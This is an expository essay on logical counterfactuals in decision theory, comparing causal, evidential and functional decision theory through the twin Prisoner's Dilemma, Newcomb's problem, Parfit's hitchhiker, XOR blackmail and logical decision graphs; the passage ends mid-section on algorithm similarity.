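# Logical counterfactuals: how one algorithm can depend on another, and how decision graphs represent it

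## What is being asked when we ask whether one algorithm depends on another?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical or computational fact, such as an algorithm's output, were different. One example is "If this program had returned another answer, its copy would have returned that answer too." Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Logical counterfactuals come up there because an agent that runs a fixed procedure has to compare the act the procedure will produce with acts it will never produce. Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate these claims, and some doubt that a good decision requires them.

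The simplest case is a game between two copies of one program. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs below come from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
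| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that both players are the same deterministic program, that each knows this, and that each cares only about its own payoff. To decide what to return, the program seems to need to know what would happen if it returned C and what would happen if it returned D, but one of those suppositions cannot be true.

### The impossible antecedent

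A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm is a particular procedure for computing one. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top and someone who adds it from the bottom follow different algorithms but compute the same function. A deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) also distinguishes algorithms from computations. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm whose output varies with X and with the number it multiplies. The product 678 × 987 is a computation with a single output, because its inputs are all fixed. Once the program in the game receives the game's description as input, it too is a computation with a single output.

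If this output is C, anyone with enough patience could prove it by writing out the steps, as one proves a sum. The sentence "this program, on this input, outputs D" is then false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, unlike "it rained in Paris yesterday", which may be false but describes something that could have happened. Philosophers call a counterfactual conditional with an impossible antecedent (if-clause) a counterpossible. "If this program had output D, its copy would have defected" is an example.

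The program in the game has to settle what its own code returns, when its opponent is running the same code. This question is easily confused with two others, whose antecedents are possible. One is what would happen if a cosmic ray struck the hardware and made one machine print D. The other is what would happen if a programmer rewrote one player's code, after the copying, so that it defects. In both cases the other copy still cooperates, and the altered player collects 3. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a programmer who can make this change should do so.

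The natural way to find out what follows from a supposition, which is to assume it and derive consequences, proves too much when we already know that the supposition is false. Here we know that the output is C. It follows that either the output is C or the payoff is 3, because an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is. If we then assume that the output is D, and so not C, the payoff must be 3. The same steps would prove that the payoff is 0, or a million. Every statement follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion. A program that ranked its acts by what logically follows from them could therefore credit an act it does not take with any payoff.

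Ordinary counterfactuals already raise a similar problem. A 2009 post on the forum Less Wrong, *Decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that someone ate yesterday and nobody ever heated. If it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted. But on the logician's plain reading, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so it is equally true that the heated butter would not have melted. People mean something stronger than this. With butter, we can at least change the temperature, keep the laws of physics, and work out the rest. This method fails for the program, because the laws we would want to keep are the ones that make the output C. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it output something else, and how that would affect other logical statements. They were not sure that these questions are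 meaningful.

There is some reason to think that they are. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein's shorter conference paper on the same subject, uses the example of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Much cryptography relies on such problems. It seems correct to say that if P were equal to NP, Internet cryptography would fail, and this would still seem correct after someone had proved that P and NP differ. Given that proof, however, pure logic cannot favour the claim over its opposite. The example is evidence about how people reason rather than a theory, but it suggests that there is something for a theory to capture.

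### What causal decision theorists compute

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Many writers state it using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework of causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a rule (often a probability distribution) that fixes each node's value given the nodes that point to it. The do-operator computes what would happen if a variable took some value. It sets the variable to that value, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes the variables downstream, leaving everything else unchanged.

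The post *Decision theory* gives an example in which the season influences whether the beach is sunny, and sunshine and the day of the week together influence how many people go there. To evaluate "if last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers", we keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny regardless of the season, and recompute the number of beach-goers. Setting the weather this way cuts the arrow from the season to the weather. The cut is needed because learning that Wednesday was sunny would be some evidence that it was summer, but imagining different weather gives us no reason to imagine a different season.

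In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the graph has a node for the agent's act, a node for the opponent's act, and arrows from both to the agent's payoff. No arrow joins the two acts, since neither player can influence the other. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates. Setting the agent's act to C or D does not change p, so the expected payoff is 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p for C and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 for D. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for every p. Both copies reason this way and defect, so each gets 1, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

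The sum 2p + 1 includes a case in which the agent defects while its copy cooperates, which two identical deterministic programs cannot produce on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a fault in the theory, but they report that many decision theorists, including Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce, hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, because the agent does better by defecting whatever the opponent does. Bar-Hillel and Margalit objected in 1972 that the two acts have to match, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. The argument for defection works if the agent can hold the opponent's act fixed while varying its own. When the programs have no causal link, this is true of the physical events, but it is disputed whether it is also true of the outputs.

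### What evidential decision theorists compute

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. The agent conditions on the act as it would on any other evidence, without doing surgery on a graph. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article, illustrates the contrast between conditioning and surgery with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. To judge "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did", we add a report to what we believe about the actual world, in which Kennedy certainly died. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is about what would have happened if Oswald's decision had been changed, and most people who accept the first sentence reject this one.

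In symbols, let U(o) be the utility of an outcome o. The two theories score an act a as follows, with each sum running over the possible outcomes:

EDT: Σ U(o) · P(o | a)

CDT: Σ U(o) · P(a □→ o)

P(o | a) is the probability of o given the news that the agent does a. The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual "if the agent were to do a, then o would happen". The do-operator is one way of computing this counterfactual.

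For the twins, conditioning gives the answer that Soares and Fallenstein want. Given that the agent cooperates, its copy certainly cooperates, and the payoff is 2. Given that it defects, its copy certainly defects, and the payoff is 1. So the agent cooperates, without having to consider the outcome that cannot occur.

Conditional probabilities cause trouble when the agent knows too much about itself. The probability of o given a is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a. If a deterministic agent has worked out that it will cooperate, the probability that it defects is zero, so probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined and the agent cannot compare the two options. Keeping the agent slightly uncertain about its own act avoids dividing by zero, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which this makes matters worse. Suppose an agent is almost certain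 to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best option, its hardware is damaged, and it would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best option therefore looks bad, because the calculation reflects what might cause the agent to take it, and the agent needed to know what would happen if it did.

### Newcomb's problem

The most famous test of these theories involves a predictor instead of a copy. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states it as follows. An agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the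 million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The predictor has left, and the contents of box B will not change.

An agent who follows CDT treats the chance q that box B is full as unaffected by her act. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes. An agent who follows EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B. But the zero-probability problem arises here too. If she is already certain that she will two-box, she cannot condition on one-boxing, so she two-boxes whatever else she believes about the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with noticing, in 1977, that suitably extreme prior beliefs can lead an EDT agent to do anything.

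Newcomb's problem closely resembles the twin case. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in dollars: $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. Newcomb's problem has the same four possible payoffs, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are fundamentally the same. But in Newcomb's problem the other party need not be a player or a duplicate of the agent. She may work from a mental model, notes or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the model produces the same output as the agent, and does so before the agent begins to think. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the debate between the two schools as ongoing.

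Yudkowsky observes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that any deterministic agent, whether its decision theory is orthodox or not, imagines one world for each act it considers, and that all but one of these worlds are logically inconsistent. The agent can imagine them all because it does not yet know which one is real. He adds that no experiment can settle which theory describes these worlds correctly, because the agent observes only the consequences of the act it performs. An agent who two-boxes and finds $1,000 learns nothing directly about what one-boxing would have brought. Followers of CDT, EDT and rival theories can therefore agree on every observed fact and still disagree about what the other acts would have led to.

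### Two calculators

The twins' actions are connected even though neither twin causes the other to act. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this connection with two calculators that are far apart and both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, barring a malfunction, even if no signal passes between them.

This differs from a causal connection, such as the one between a calculator in Paris and a scribe who writes down what it displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, because the display affects what she writes. It also differs from a merely statistical connection. Suppose that the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The matching sums resemble the scribe's case in that we are inclined to say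 both displays would have been different if 6288 + 1048 had come to something else, but neither display affects the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators don't need a shared history to agree. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, but one built by humans and one built on the opposite side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would agree just as well. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence and stay neutral about what kind of thing a function is.

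Yudkowsky's earlier paper has a sharper argument against the appeal to history. In it, an observer inspects two calculators transistor by transistor, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both ready to compute 678 × 987. A trustworthy source then tells the observer that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and the observer might give each a probability of 50%. In a purely physical causal graph, full knowledge of the starting conditions should make the two displays independent, so there would be a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. No sensible person would bet on those terms. Yudkowsky's observer would gladly pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia shows the first number, and the same for a ticket on Neptune showing the second, but would not pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen. The observer knows all the relevant physics but is still uncertain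 about the arithmetic, and this logical uncertainty affects both displays together.

The betting argument shows that beliefs about the two displays should change together, but it does not by itself show what would have happened if the product had been different. Once the observer does the multiplication and gets 669186, there is no uncertainty left about either display. Yet it seems as plausible as before that both would have shown another number if the product had been different. An agent choosing an act needs counterfactual claims like this one, including claims about an output it may be able to predict. Two calculators doing the same calculation are also an easy case. Most predictors and opponents are at best roughly similar to the agent, so it is much less clear which things should change together.

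### Where the question came from

Writers on Less Wrong brought these strands together in 2009. In August, Wei Dai posted "Towards a New Decision Theory", the origin of what is now called updateless decision theory. Dai also asked Yudkowsky why he had not said sooner that his then-unpublished theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a short list of starting ideas that included an example with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus. Its core advice was to choose as though one controlled the output of the abstract computation one implements, and with it every other instance of that computation. His longer paper followed in 2010. In a forum post that year, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Gary Drescher raised a difficulty for this advice.

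Papers differ on whom they credit with the idea that one should vary the algorithm's logical output, not the hardware's physical output. In their long report, Soares and Fallenstein say that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had the idea independently. In their conference paper, they name Dai and Yudkowsky instead. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai, Drescher and Spohn among those who had explored ideas like their functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output of its decision function.

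Soares and Fallenstein took up the subject because they were concerned about very capable AI systems. They argued that tests alone cannot justify much confidence in such a system, because it may meet situations its designers never imagined. As an example, they cited Bird and Layzell's evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit, which instead turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They wanted an exact definition of the best available action, even if nobody could ever run it, so that engineers would know what practical methods were approximating.

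They thought designers could not leave the matter to the machine, even though it has every reason to improve its own reasoning, and their argument returns to the twins. An agent that follows CDT and expects to be copied tomorrow will rewrite itself today to cooperate with its copy, since the rewriting causes both later versions to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it will decline, because rewriting itself then has no effect on the other machine. Its goals are the same on both days, but it treats different things as varying with its choice, and more intelligence in pursuit of the same goals does not correct this. An agent, or its designer, first needs to know which other facts, physical and mathematical, would be different if a deterministic algorithm returned an output other than the one it does return, and which would stay the same.

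## How does a decision graph use logical dependence once it is given?

Once someone has drawn a graph of which facts depend on the output of the agent's algorithm, the agent can reuse most of Pearl's method for causal graphs. The new element is the logical node, a variable that stands for the output of a computation rather than a physical event. A graph with both logical and physical nodes is called a logical decision network, or logical graph. Yudkowsky argued for such graphs in his early writings on timeless decision theory, and he and Soares later used them to state functional decision theory. Given the graph, most of the well-known decision problems can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic. Writers still disagree about what the agent should change in the graph when it considers an act.

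### Why a physical graph is not enough

In a causal graph, if neither of two variables causes the other, and we know all their common causes and none of their common effects, then our remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of our remaining uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky's forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains this with an example. Someone writes a letter on Earth, copies it, and sends one copy to Mars and the other to Venus in separate envelopes. If we haven't seen the letter, we can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one. If we read the letter before it was copied, opening the Mars envelope adds nothing to what we know about the Venus one. Knowledge of the common cause "screens off" each envelope from the other.

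Yudkowsky's calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987, break this rule if the graph contains only physical events. Let F be the factory that made them, C_M and C_N the internal states of the two machines before they run, and O_M and O_N the numbers they display. The arrows run F → C_M → O_M and F → C_N → O_N. An observer who has inspected both machines knows C_M and C_N, so the graph implies

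P(O_M, O_N | C_M, C_N) = P(O_M | C_M, C_N) × P(O_N | C_M, C_N).

This equation gives one particular mismatch a 25% chance, though no sensible person would bet on it. An arrow from one display to the other would correct this probability, but the machines run at the same moment and are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Yudkowsky concludes that the displays have a common ancestor missing from the graph. He adds a node, O_P, for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each display. Knowing C_M and C_N then no longer means knowing every common cause, so the rule holds again.

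We don't observe O_P directly, but learn its value from something connected to it, such as a third calculator or a calculation on paper. Once we know that value, our remaining uncertainty about each of the two displays comes from things like stray radiation, which may strike one machine and miss the other, so the uncertainties are independent. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* includes a version in which the machines occasionally make errors. If two calculators show 56,088 for the same calculation and a third shows 56,086, we would probably infer that the true answer is 56,088, much as we infer a hidden physical cause from several noisy effects.

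Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as our uncertainty about physical causes. He warns against taking the new arrows to mean that a number physically causes a screen to light up. A reasoner who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would have no uncertainty about the computation and would not need the node for this purpose. Yudkowsky leaves open how to assign probabilities to the possible answers to sums nobody has done, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now.

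The same argument justifies adding a node for the agent's own decision to the graph. Suppose the agent has read its own source code and that of a predictor containing a copy of the agent, but has not yet worked out what it will do. Its act and the predictor's act are correlated, neither causes the other, and the agent knows the physical history they share. By the screening-off rule, the two acts must have an unobserved common ancestor, which Yudkowsky takes to be the output of the agent's decision computation. He raises the objection that he got the answer he wanted to Newcomb's problem simply by stipulating that changing one instance of a computation changes all the others. He replies that the pattern of correlations requires this node, and he invites readers to produce another causal graph that fits the same data.

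This is a good reply to the charge that he made up the node to get the answer he wanted, but it does not show that an agent should treat the node as what it sets when it chooses. A follower of CDT could accept the whole graph, logical node included, and still set only the physical act. Yudkowsky grants in his longer paper that one can use his diagrams without adopting his decision procedure. *Decision theory* describes a position in between, in which an agent sets a node for its "innards", the physical makeup that produces its decisions. A predictor who scans the agent's brain is causally downstream of that makeup, so this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem without any logical node. The approach seems to fail where there is no scan. For instance, if distant strangers independently built a machine that runs the same program as the agent, setting the agent's innards would leave that machine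 unchanged.

### From "true" to "do"

In the framework Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has a model of the world and modifies it once for each act it considers. Each modified model is called a "hypothetical". The agent calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and performs the act whose hypothetical has the highest. CDT, EDT and FDT differ in the kind of model the agent uses and how the agent modifies it.

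An FDT agent wants a hypothetical in which its decision function has a different output. The most direct way to write this uses an operator called "true", which takes any logical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. It could be used for mathematics in general. One could ask, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Let P be the agent's probability distribution, x its observations, and V the utility it receives. The rule would be to choose the act a that maximises

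E[V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)].

Unfortunately, nobody knows how to define this operator. A definition would amount to a general theory of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask for less. They assume that the agent receives, along with P, a graph G that shows how changing a logical variable affects all the others. They can then use Pearl's do-operator, and the rule becomes: choose the act a that maximises

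E[V | do(N = a)],

where N is the node in G that stands for the output of FDT on the inputs P, G and x. The agent applies the operator to N and takes the average utility in the hypothetical that results. The formula for CDT has the same form, with the physical act in place of N. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper that defends the theory, puts the difference in a slogan: *Cheating Death in Damascus* advises agents to intervene on their algorithm and not on their action.

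This moves the difficulty with "true" into G, which has to contain the answers that the operator would have supplied. CDT also takes a graph as an input, but Pearl gave a detailed account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no one has done the same for the other dependencies in G, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The rule does give a definite answer whenever people already agree about the graph.

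The rule may look circular because N stands for the output of FDT on inputs that include G, and N is itself part of G. The agent can still use the rule before it knows its decision, because it needs only a name for its output, just as a mathematician can write "let y be the billionth prime" and reason about y without knowing its value. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that a model can contain a description of itself without needing an endless series of nested descriptions. For any computable procedure that accepts a program's code as one of its inputs, the theorem guarantees that some program carries out the procedure with its own code as that input. A simple case is a quine, a finite program that prints its own complete text.

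Yudkowsky and Soares found that it doesn't help to replace the impossible antecedent, in which the agent's function has another output, with a possible one, in which the agent uses another function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted the function that the agent actually uses. If the agent imagines changing only the function in its own head, the prediction no longer matches the act. To restore the match, it has to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts as if that function behaved differently, so it is again asking what would happen if its function had another output.

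### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, N has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. A separate node for whether the predictor is right also has an arrow to the prediction, and the predictor is right with 99% probability. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the contents of the box determine the payoff.

Setting N to "one-box" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 99% chance of holding the million. Setting N to "two-box" makes the agent take both and leaves a 1% chance that box B is full. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same values that an EDT agent reaches by conditioning, and an FDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing, apparently a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

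A common objection is that an agent who follows this reasoning will become nearly certain that box B is full, and should then take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent is confident because its function outputs "one-box", so its confidence does not carry over to a hypothetical in which it takes both boxes. To imagine that case, the agent sets N to "two-box" and recomputes the prediction, and the box is then probably empty. A causal decision theorist will reply that two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the box contains. But this comparison holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is the step in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They admit that their method has its own version of the dominance argument, so neither side can settle the dispute by appealing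 to dominance.

All of this depends on the arrow from N to the prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the colour of the agent's eyes. The predictor may be as accurate as before, but its prediction doesn't depend on the output of the agent's function, so the graph has no arrow from N to the prediction. The chance that box B is full is therefore the same for both acts, and a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes.

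In the title problem of that paper, CDT has trouble reaching a stable answer, but the logical graph gives one. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000. Death chose a city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of where the man would be. In the logical graph, N has arrows to both the man's location and Death's. The man dies either way, getting 0 if N is "stay" and −1 if N is "flee", so he stays. In the CDT graph, Death's location does not vary with the act. If the man thinks that Death is in Damascus with probability p, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1. The more confident he becomes that he will be in one city, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better the other city looks.

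Now suppose that fleeing is free, and someone offers him a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how it will land. In the logical graph, either city is worth 0 without the coin. Choosing a city by the coin gives him a 50% chance of living, for a value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, so he buys it. A follower of CDT values staying at 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000p. At least one of these is 500 or more, so he declines the coin, although he knows he is certain to die without it. The paper takes this argument from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. It is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because few people want to defend refusing the coin.

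### What a logical update has to change

A logical update sets a logical node to a new value and revises the rest of the graph to match. The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* points out that when the graph contains logical nodes, the usual description of the do-operator does not specify whether to cut the arrows into the agent's node, or whether to forget what the agent has already observed downstream of it.

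In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky had given a reason for cutting the arrows into the agent's output. Suppose an agent has seven possible actions, worth 1 to 7 in order. It correctly values the seventh at 7, then considers the sixth and reasons, "I always choose the best action, and I know of one worth 7. So if I choose the sixth, the sixth must be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but the sixth action is worth 6. The mistake is to reason from the output of the calculation back to the calculation itself. If the agent cuts the arrows, it can suppose that it chooses the sixth action without concluding anything about why.

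Ordinary causal graphs do not require forgetting, because everything causally downstream of an act happens after it, and the agent cannot have observed it when choosing. In a graph with logical dependence, a prediction of the agent's output is downstream of N, but it may have been made years earlier, and the agent may have seen its results.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the standard example. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take the agent to town only if she expects the agent to pay her once they arrive, when she can't enforce the deal. In the post, being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The node "Does my algorithm pay?" has one arrow to the rescue and another to the payment. The agent is now in town and must decide whether to pay.

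If the agent forgets that it is in town, it reasons as follows. If the node is "yes", the driver rescues it and it pays, for a total of 1,000 − 1 = +999. If the node is "no", the driver leaves it in the desert, and it gets 0. So it pays. If it does not forget, it is in town on either supposition, and it gets 999 for paying and 1,000 for refusing. The two questions together give four versions of the logical do-operator:

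| | Cut the arrows in? | Forget downstream observations? | Paying | Refusing | Choice in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Yes | No | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Option 2 | Yes | Yes | 999 | 0 | Pay |
| Option 3 | No | No | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Option 4 | No | Yes | 999 | 0 | Pay |

The rows without forgetting assume a tiny chance that the driver has made a mistake. With a perfect driver, "I am in town and I refuse" has zero probability, so an agent cannot condition on it. Option 3 is EDT. An agent that uses option 1 or 3 and has not already committed to paying would refuse in town. The driver foresees this, so the agent never reaches town and gets 0. Yudkowsky had already described the second kind of behaviour in an agent that recomputes the consequences of its output even when it knows what they were.

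Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result without an explicit step of forgetting. Their version of FDT has a separate node for the function's output on each possible observation. The agent uses its observation to choose which node to set, and does not condition on the observation. They work this out for Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the other box's $1,000 behind on seeing B full. The predictor errs 1% of the time. An agent that sees two full boxes sets the node for "what I do when I see a full box". Let q be the probability that it would take both boxes on seeing B empty. Setting the node to "one-box" has an expected value of $990,000 + $10q. Setting it to "two-box" yields 0.01 × $1,001,000 from the predictor's mistakes and 0.99 × $1,000q from the other cases, or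 $10,010 + $990q in total. One-boxing has the higher expected value for every q, so the agent takes only box B.

Some people will see this as a reason to reject forgetting, and another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases involves a larger loss. A blackmailer can start a computer program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Paying as a policy costs $1,000, and refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the demand, when it knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because agents who choose this way lose less on average.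 Someone who thinks a decision should serve the agent in the situation it knows it is in will not find that reason sufficient.

*Operationalizing FDT* goes further and has the agent never update its probabilities on observations, in order to avoid double counting. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a sleeper wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she never remembers an earlier waking. On one common view, she should think on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads, because it involves two wakings. At each waking, someone offers her a bet on tails. If she sets a logical node, she decides for both wakings together, so she also counts two wins if the coin landed tails. With both the probability and the winnings doubled, she will risk up to $4 to win $1, although over many repetitions she would break even at $2. Never updating on observations removes the doubled probability, but it requires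 a sharp line between observing and reasoning. The agent may change its beliefs after working through an argument in its head, but not after reading a result off a calculator. The post concedes that this line is arbitrary.

### XOR blackmail

The hitchhiker case rules out options 1 and 3 for anyone who wants the agent to pay without a prior commitment, but it does not distinguish between options 2 and 4. We need a case in which a correlation runs through something the agent's choice does not affect to distinguish them. XOR blackmail is close to such a case. "XOR" is the exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

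An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

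An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. But paying has no effect on the termites. In the logical graph, the node for "what I do on receiving the letter" has arrows to the act and to the sending of the letter, but none to the infestation. Let p be the probability of termites. An agent whose function outputs "pay" loses $1,000,000 if there are termites, in which case no letter comes, and $1,000 if there are none. Her expected loss is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p). An agent whose function outputs "refuse" has an expected loss of $1,000,000p, so refusing is better by $1,000(1 − p). (*Cheating Death in Damascus* counts the $1,000 whether or not the letter arrives, so the difference there is exactly $1,000, but refusing is still better.) CDT also recommends refusing, but its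 hypothetical is odd because the agent imagines paying, still receiving the letter and still having termites, which would mean that the infallible predictor was wrong.

Options 2 and 4 give the same result for this letter. The letter is an effect of both the infestation and the agent's policy, which are unrelated until she conditions on it. Because the letter is downstream of her node, she forgets it under both options, which removes the apparent link between paying and termites.

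*Operationalizing FDT* therefore replaces the letter with a proof. Early in life, before thinking about decision theory, you prove that either you will die soon or you will set fire to $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money is not upstream of your death in the logical graph. Under option 4, you keep the arrows into your action and condition on burning the $10. Given the proof, this implies that you will not die soon, so you burn the money. Under option 2, you cut those arrows first, so supposing that you burn the money tells you nothing about whether you will die soon, and you keep the money. The link between burning the money and surviving did not come from an observation downstream of your choice, so forgetting such observations does not remove it. The disagreement between CDT and EDT therefore recurs in the logical graph, with option 2 corresponding to CDT and option 4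 to EDT.

It is not clear that anyone could be in this position. In the ordinary version, a trustworthy letter creates the link, but an agent that never updates on observations would have to find the link by pure deduction, and it is hard to see how it could if the two facts had no logical connection of the relevant kind. The post mentions the possibility that the situation cannot arise as one way out. Others are to pay, to refuse because one would have wanted to commit to refusing before finding the proof, or to refuse because burning money does not bring about survival. The post leaves the choice between the two options open. It notes that option 4 seems more likely to favour cooperation with distant agents whose choices merely correlate with one's own, which some readers will see as an advantage.

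Both options also require a kind of forgetting that no one has defined. Some of the facts downstream of an algorithm's output are mathematical, and the agent may have proved them. It then has to forget the value of such a fact while remembering how that fact relates to others. This is harder to picture than forgetting that one is in town.

### Two gaps

Soares and Fallenstein examined the graphical approach in 2015 and named two obstacles to making it a complete theory. The first is that no one has a method for constructing the graph from a description of the world. CDT has a milder form of this problem, since an accurate description would represent the agent as a large collection of transistors or neurons, and someone has to decide which of them make up the single node for "the agent's act". A logical graph also requires us to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them.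 In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, we can draw one node for the algorithm A() with an arrow to each player's act only because we were told that the players are identical. Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is in a foreign programming language, or whose author has disguised it. Recognising exact copies would not be enough either, because an opponent might mirror the agent only 80% of the time.

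The second obstacle is that no one has defined how a logical update spreads from one algorithm to another. If an opponent's program refers explicitly to the agent's program, changing the agent's output clearly affects the opponent's. But an opponent may reason like the agent without referring to it, or may base its choice on a rough model of the agent. The do-operator cannot determine what happens in these cases, because it only carries changes along arrows already in the graph.

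Later work has left both gaps open. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt whether Pearl's framework can represent every dependence they need, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves the theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms to future work, because the right graph is obvious in the cases it discusses. *Operationalizing FDT* starts building the graph from an intuitive guess, which the agent then checks against its probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein also noticed that closing the second gap would make the graph unnecessary. The environment can be treated as one large algorithm that contains the agent, so a method for working out how A() = a affects every other algorithm could be applied directly to the environment to find the payoff.

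## How similar must two algorithms be, and how much weight does the connection get?

When two players run the same program on the same input, a logical graph needs only one node for both of them. How to draw the graph is less clear when their programs are only similar. In the version of the twin case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent reasons that her twin will match her because the twin runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The paper gives no test for how close the approximation has to be.

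### Same code, same algorithm, same function

Two programs have the same code if their texts are identical. A program in Python and one in Java have different code, but they use the same algorithm if they go through the same steps. Programs with different algorithms can still compute the same function, just as different ways of adding up a column of figures give the same total.

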